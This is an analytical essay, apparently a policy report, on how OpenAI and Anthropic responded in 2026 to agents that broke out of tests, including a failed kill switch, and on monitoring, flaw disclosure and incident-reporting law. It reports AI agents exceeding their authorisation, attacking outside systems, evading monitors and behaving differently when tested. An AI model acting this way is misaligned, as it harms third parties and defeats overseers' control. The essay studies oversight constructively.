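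The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. In June, agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days after that.

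OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had paused the long-running model earlier in the year for a similar reason, but this time it gave up a planned product launch.

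The September response was much faster than the one that began in May. If OpenAI noticed the agent on 20 September, it went from one agent's breach to a broad pause in no more than five days. But the breach happened under the stricter security requirements that had justified the August restart. A rule about when to pause also depends on being able to stop the agents, and Robinson cites a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop one.

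### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its test records and halted external tests of hacking ability. It found that its own models had entered real computer systems. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. The office also complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

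Anthropic acted about three months after it first held records that showed the problem, and almost at once after somebody there read them. Response time measured from the reading is a poor measure to reward, because a company that reads less would look faster. Measuring from when the company first held the records seems harsh, though, because no company reads everything its models write.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, says the company reported three incidents on 30 July. An outside partner had set up the test environment wrongly, which left the models with internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release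 had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer, differing mainly in how much training they stopped. Anthropic halted the tests and, for several weeks, suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. In mid-August, the companies appeared to disagree about pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

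By the end of August, Anthropic was ready to test again. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the company's new measures: stronger containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, changes to the models, and a planned independent review by METR. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. According to one anonymous Reuters source, an OpenAI executive made a similar transfer in August, reassigning a quarter of the company's production engineers.

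A third pause became public through Anthropic's filing for a share offering. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed the pre-training of a new base model by more than a month. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic mainly wanted better protection against theft of its models and other intellectual property, not against agents that break out of tests, though tighter security might help with both. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

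### What the pauses cost and what ended them

| Pause | What stopped | How long | Known cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Internal use of one model | Not published | Lost use by staff | New tests, training and monitoring |
| OpenAI, early July | Hacking tests | About two days | A short delay | A rebuilt internal service |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Delays to research; more monitoring | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
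| OpenAI, largest run | One planned training run | Until 28 August | Further delay | New security requirements |
| OpenAI, after 20 September | Training, testing and use of the most capable models with tools | No end date announced in September | Stopped research | OpenAI required additional safeguards first |
| Anthropic, tests | External hacking tests | From 23 July, a little over five weeks | Engineers moved to security | New rules and containment |
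| Anthropic, training environments | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic, new base model | Start of pre-training | More than a month | Possible lost revenue | Stronger protection against theft |

Neither company has said how much its pauses cost. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", which could mean millions of dollars or billions. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had an interest in how the pauses looked. A large cost makes a company seem responsible, but it can also worry investors.

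The companies mostly resumed work when they had finished a list of improvements. This is practical when nobody can measure the risk, because engineers can check whether a network is isolated but not whether the chance of another attack has fallen below some limit. But such a list covers only the failures people have thought of. OpenAI's engineers completed one list on 6 July and a much longer one in August, and agents got past a restriction after each.

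### Two readings of the pauses

These decisions may show that AI developers can delay important work without first measuring the risk. Neither company published a probability of another attack before it stopped work. OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model could do, before it had harmed anyone. OpenAI's threshold, like the FAA's qualitative test for an unsafe condition, required no estimate of probability. OpenAI had also written the threshold beforehand, so its managers had to decide whether Astra met it, which is easier than deciding whether safety is worth delaying the year's most important product.

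The opposing view is that developers make such sacrifices only after a public incident. OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking rules in May, let the test continue in June and stopped it for two days in early July. Executives had reportedly turned down the employees' request because it would slow the testing. Every broad pause with a known date came after 21 July, when the agents' actions became public. Even the Astra decision came 17 days later, when OpenAI was already under scrutiny.

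Publicity about OpenAI can't have caused two of its decisions, which counts against the simplest version of this view. OpenAI had paused the long-running model before the attack, and on 19 July its responders began stopping the hacking tests before they knew of any link with Hugging Face. The attack also brought new evidence along with the bad press. In June, a responder could reasonably have doubted that agents in a test would go on to attack another company, but by 20 July nobody could doubt it. As with the GPT-4o rollback, the evidence and the bad press arrived too close together for outsiders to separate their effects.

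Anthropic's case is slight evidence that information about a risk can prompt a company to act even when it has not been embarrassed. Anthropic began its review within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, which did not embarrass Anthropic but showed that this kind of failure could happen. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley likewise found that US airlines improved after other companies' accidents. Information was probably only part of the reason, because Anthropic may also have feared that somebody else would find its incidents first.

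Cost explains the pattern better than publicity alone. Before the attack, OpenAI is known to have paused only one model's internal use and, for two days, one kind of test. It stopped training the models it planned to sell only after the attack. Cost also helped to explain the different responses to the A320 and 737 MAX faults. Anthropic's delay of a base model may be an exception, because the company cited the risk of theft without mentioning a particular theft. The reported filing doesn't date the delay, which could have come before or after the events of July.

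The public record is also incomplete. Companies may have paused other models after small signals, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, and had no reason to announce it. They may also have ignored many warnings that nobody reported because nothing went wrong. Reporters looked for the employees' emails after the attack, so the emails can't be used to estimate how often executives reject such requests, or how often they would be right to.

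OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far for the more hopeful reading, because the company gave up a planned launch over its own test results. But it did so two months after the attack and within days of another breach. A similar decision in a year when no agent had been in the news would be stronger evidence.

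## How far the lessons carry over to AI developers

A team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers also saw signs of danger before the loss of Challenger and the second 737 MAX crash. Two papers from 2026 argue that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. If so, evidence from other industries should help predict how quickly these companies will fix known flaws. But AI models differ from aircraft in ways that can make the response faster or slower.

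### The argument from past disasters

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are prone to gradually accepting warning signs, as Vaughan described at NASA. They compare AI development with the Challenger disaster, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and find the same four mechanisms in each field.

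| Mechanism | In a past disaster | In AI laboratories, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's late schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Rivalry between companies, and between the US and China, puts the burden of proof on staff who urge caution |
| False assurance | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Each launch without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
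| Structural secrecy | Knowledge of small faults at Three Mile Island never reached people who could act on it | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch |
| Weak outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the FAA | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, and contradictory readings kept the operators from understanding what was happening in the reactor. Because they could not treat every minor fault as a crisis, they had for years relied on workarounds, which they did not systematically report. Their training covered expected faults but not this combination.

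None of these mechanisms requires bad intentions, so Barkett and colleagues think an organisation can complete every safety check and still drift towards failure. They recommend safety teams with the authority to stop a launch, and an investigator as independent as the NTSB.

Some events of 2026 fit this account. OpenAI's executives reportedly refused closer monitoring because testing had to move quickly, and nothing suggests that what one team saw in May influenced the staff who let a test continue in June. There is also evidence of weak oversight. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was the most extensive independent assessment so far, but redactions removed most of the decisive evidence.

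Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar conclusion from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of parts, people and incentives. They reject the idea that AI is so new that developers must reinvent safety. One of their examples is a US healthcare model that helped decide which patients got extra care. It used treatment costs to measure how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model could predict costs perfectly and still have this flaw, so testing its accuracy would not reveal it.

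### What three disasters can establish

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases for the quality of the records, and acknowledge that the cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. This makes it more plausible that the dynamics exist at AI companies too, but makes them less useful for predicting disasters. If nearly every company in a dangerous industry is under production pressure, knowing that a company is under pressure doesn't help predict whether it will have a disaster.

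Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues consider this consistent both with drift and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose testing whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

The test is a good idea but will be hard to run. If some rival launches a model almost every month, nearly any revision will come within a month of a launch, whatever prompted the revision. Researchers would need several years of revisions and would have to check whether each one made the rules looser or stricter. OpenAI's wider monitoring after July 2026, for example, was a stricter rule that followed new safety information, so it would count as learning.

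Kroll and colleagues claim that people knew about the hazards well before past disasters but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. This describes the Osprey's gearbox better than the MD-11's bearings, because Boeing knew that the bearings broke but misjudged what would happen next. An AI developer could make either mistake. Better incentives would help if it failed to act on a known hazard, but if it misjudged the consequences of a flaw, somebody would need to question its analysis.

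Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### How a model differs from a machine

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restore an earlier version for every user within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Airbus had a similarly simple remedy for the A320, but mechanics had to apply it to thousands of aircraft.

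Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. They can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies. In the example with a weekly harm of 100 and a mitigation cost of 10, suppose that only 40% of use moves to the corrected version. The correction then removes only 40% of the harm, so the break-even probability rises from 10% to 25%. Some people may keep the old version because the flaw lets them do something the developer wanted to prevent. The developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before releasing weights than before launching a model it can withdraw.

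AI agents can also do harm quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a response as fast as Airbus's, which took four weeks, would have come too late.

Aviation engineers can count how often a part has broken across a fleet, but a new model has no such record. Retraining changes a model, so trials in which the old version behaved well are weaker evidence about the new one. Trials of a model are much cheaper than trials of an aircraft, though, and a developer can automate tens of thousands of them. But Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, which makes good behaviour in a trial less reassuring.

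The lack of failure rates may matter less than it seems. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply several low probabilities, sometimes supplied by the part's manufacturer, and then ignore the risk. Unsupported figures similarly reassured the maker of the Therac-25.

Developers often cannot say why a model behaves as it does. Engineers could measure the erosion on an O-ring, but Barkett and colleagues point out that with AI it is often unclear whether an odd behaviour is a warning sign. The managers in the recall experiment were less willing to act when they didn't understand the cause. If AI developers are similar, they will be slowest to deal with behaviour they cannot explain. They can still roll back to an earlier version without an explanation, provided that version doesn't have the flaw. A permanent fix may require retraining, which can introduce new faults, as happened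 when an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

One flaw can also affect many developers' models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes how researchers reported that a single imperceptible change to a text's encoding could disrupt various companies' language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

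### Where reports of AI flaws go

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, using versions up to August 2025. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make the underlying models did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% having no channel.

Policies that mentioned AI usually accepted reports of familiar security failures. For example, nine listed unauthorised access to data as in scope, and none excluded it. But only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) accepted reports of those.

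Many publicly reported problems therefore fall outside these policies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies in a public database, but only 5% of the companies treated content problems as in scope. The 41% figure may be too high, because the database relies heavily on the news media, which probably notice offensive chatbots more often than stolen passwords.

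Company policies have sometimes taken years to cover a known type of flaw. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by collecting its answers, in 2016. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first to declare such attacks in scope. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Related academic research appeared in 2019, and the software company Asana invited reports of prompt injection in 2020.

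These policy gaps don't show how quickly companies fix flaws. A company may fix a flaw that its policy doesn't mention, as the maker of the code editor Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw, or it may ignore reports of a type of flaw that its policy lists. But someone who can't tell whether a company wants a report may not send one, and the company then learns of the flaw later.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers rarely appeared to share reports with competitors, so a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to complete a different form for each. Many forms also lacked fields for details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the model version and whether the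 person had used the model through a website or another company's product.

Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI, the shared system that Longpre and colleagues propose, is first asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For other flaws, the answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. The person can then send the same report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

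The researchers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether the system speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. The system could provide a useful way to compare developers. If ten companies received the same report on the same day, and none already knew of the flaw, researchers could measure how long each took to protect its users after learning of it. Existing statistics rarely show this.

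### Time to review and patch

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to report how quickly they deal with misbehaviour by AI agents working inside the company. Other AI systems monitor these agents and flag suspicious activity for people to review. The proposed measure, "time-to-review-and-patch", is the sum of three delays:

time to review and patch = action to flag + flag to review + review to mitigation

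OpenAI has published a timeline of the September 2026 incident in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Almost 90% of the total, about two hours and 48 minutes, came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have saved little time. OpenAI needed either a quicker decision or a quicker way to stop the run, and recording when it made the decision would show which.

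The measure could also show when reviewers are overloaded. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and after automated filtering, people examine about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to review, clearing them at that rate would take nearly two years, though Anthropic would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a sharp rise in the delay as a reason to intervene. For this to work, companies would have to include unresolved flags in the measure.

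A company could also improve its figure by flagging less. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, in which testers plant known flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners check.

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to an alert but mistakenly advised that the test need not stop. The time measure alone would not have revealed this mistake. In the statistics, it could have looked like a prompt review of an alert that needed no mitigation. Planting flaws would test whether reviewers make this kind of mistake, although people may be more careful when they suspect a test. An auditor could also re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts.

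Neither measure covers flaws that outsiders report in a product such as ChatGPT. A company could apply the same method to these flaws by recording when it received each report, when someone reviewed it and when a mitigation reached users.

### What starts the legal clock

Governments have begun to set deadlines for AI developers, mainly for reporting incidents rather than fixing flaws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act has reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

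| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report | Does a flaw count if it has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or knowing facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Probably only in similar cases |
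| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2024 text) | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU code of practice (July 2025 text) | Awareness that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No, but a serious breach counts even if nobody is hurt |

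The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

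Pho (2026) says in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. Nobody had reported a death or injury, so only the fourth category could plausibly have applied. The agents had got round OpenAI's controls, but they were in a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could argue over whether that test was designed to elicit this behaviour and whether the agents had deceived the company.

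A developer that merely learns that its model flatters people therefore has no incident to report in California. If the flaw could contribute to a catastrophe, a large developer may still have to disclose it, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes a similar quarterly duty in New York.

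New York's deadline is shorter, and its trigger is better designed. Once a company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, it cannot postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation, as the firm in Mao and colleagues' recall model can. But the incident must still be one that the law covers. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the final law shares some key definitions with California's, so it probably excludes most flaws that have harmed nobody.

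The EU's code is broader in one respect. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer that had signed the code would have five days to report it.

A developer could meet any of these deadlines by filing its report on time and still leave the flaw in place. SB 53 comes closest to regulating the response, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule for serious alerts into that framework, breaking the rule could lead to a fine. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep their published promises vague. Illinois will require independent audits of compliance from the start of 2027, according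 to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and these audits may make vague promises easier to notice.

A deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem favours companies that don't look for problems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security. This would reduce that advantage, but it would also make competitors pay for monitoring that OpenAI had already decided to expand, so OpenAI had a commercial interest in the change.

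### Developers' objections

AI developers, like software companies, can receive more reports than they can examine, and a system that makes reporting easier could make this worse. If people submitted 1,000 reports a month through FLARE-AI and sent each to 12 developers, those developers would receive 12,000 in total. Many would be duplicates or descriptions of normal behaviour.

Checking reports before they reach AI developers could help get flaws fixed. A coordinating body could reproduce each flaw once, merge duplicate reports and tell every affected company. Software owners fixed a larger share of the flaws in Anthropic's bulk reports when a firm had reviewed the reports first, though those reports may also have differed in other ways. The body would need money to pay staff who could test many companies' models.

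Developers can also reasonably fear that publicity will help attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that pooling reports of unrepaired flaws would create a target, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. Publicity is especially dangerous when a flaw affects released weights, because attackers can keep using old copies after the developer releases a fix. This concern is weaker for a flaw such as flattery, which hurts people without an attacker's help. Users who know about it can be more sceptical of the chatbot's praise.

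SB 53 addresses the same concern by keeping incident reports out of public records. From January 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary, without names. This protects security details, but outsiders won't be able to tell which companies respond slowly. The state could publish each company's response times without describing the flaws.

The hardest objection to answer is that some model behaviours have no complete fix. Piao and colleagues report that OpenAI excluded problems with a model's behaviour from its reward programme for security flaws because they "cannot be fixed directly". Google likewise said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. An engineer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a model may reduce a behaviour without eliminating it.

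A company can protect people without a permanent fix. It can filter dangerous answers, restrict a feature or return to an earlier model, and record how long that took. Anthropic has offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, which work against a model's safeguards in general, even though nobody expects to eliminate jailbreaks. Google refers reports of jailbreaks to a separate programme for abuse risks.

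A partial measure helps less when someone is trying to cause the failure. If retraining cuts harmful flattery from 40% of relevant conversations to 4%, it prevents nine-tenths of the cases. If a filter cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 4%, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would also need to limit repeated attempts, for example by suspending the account after the first few attempts.
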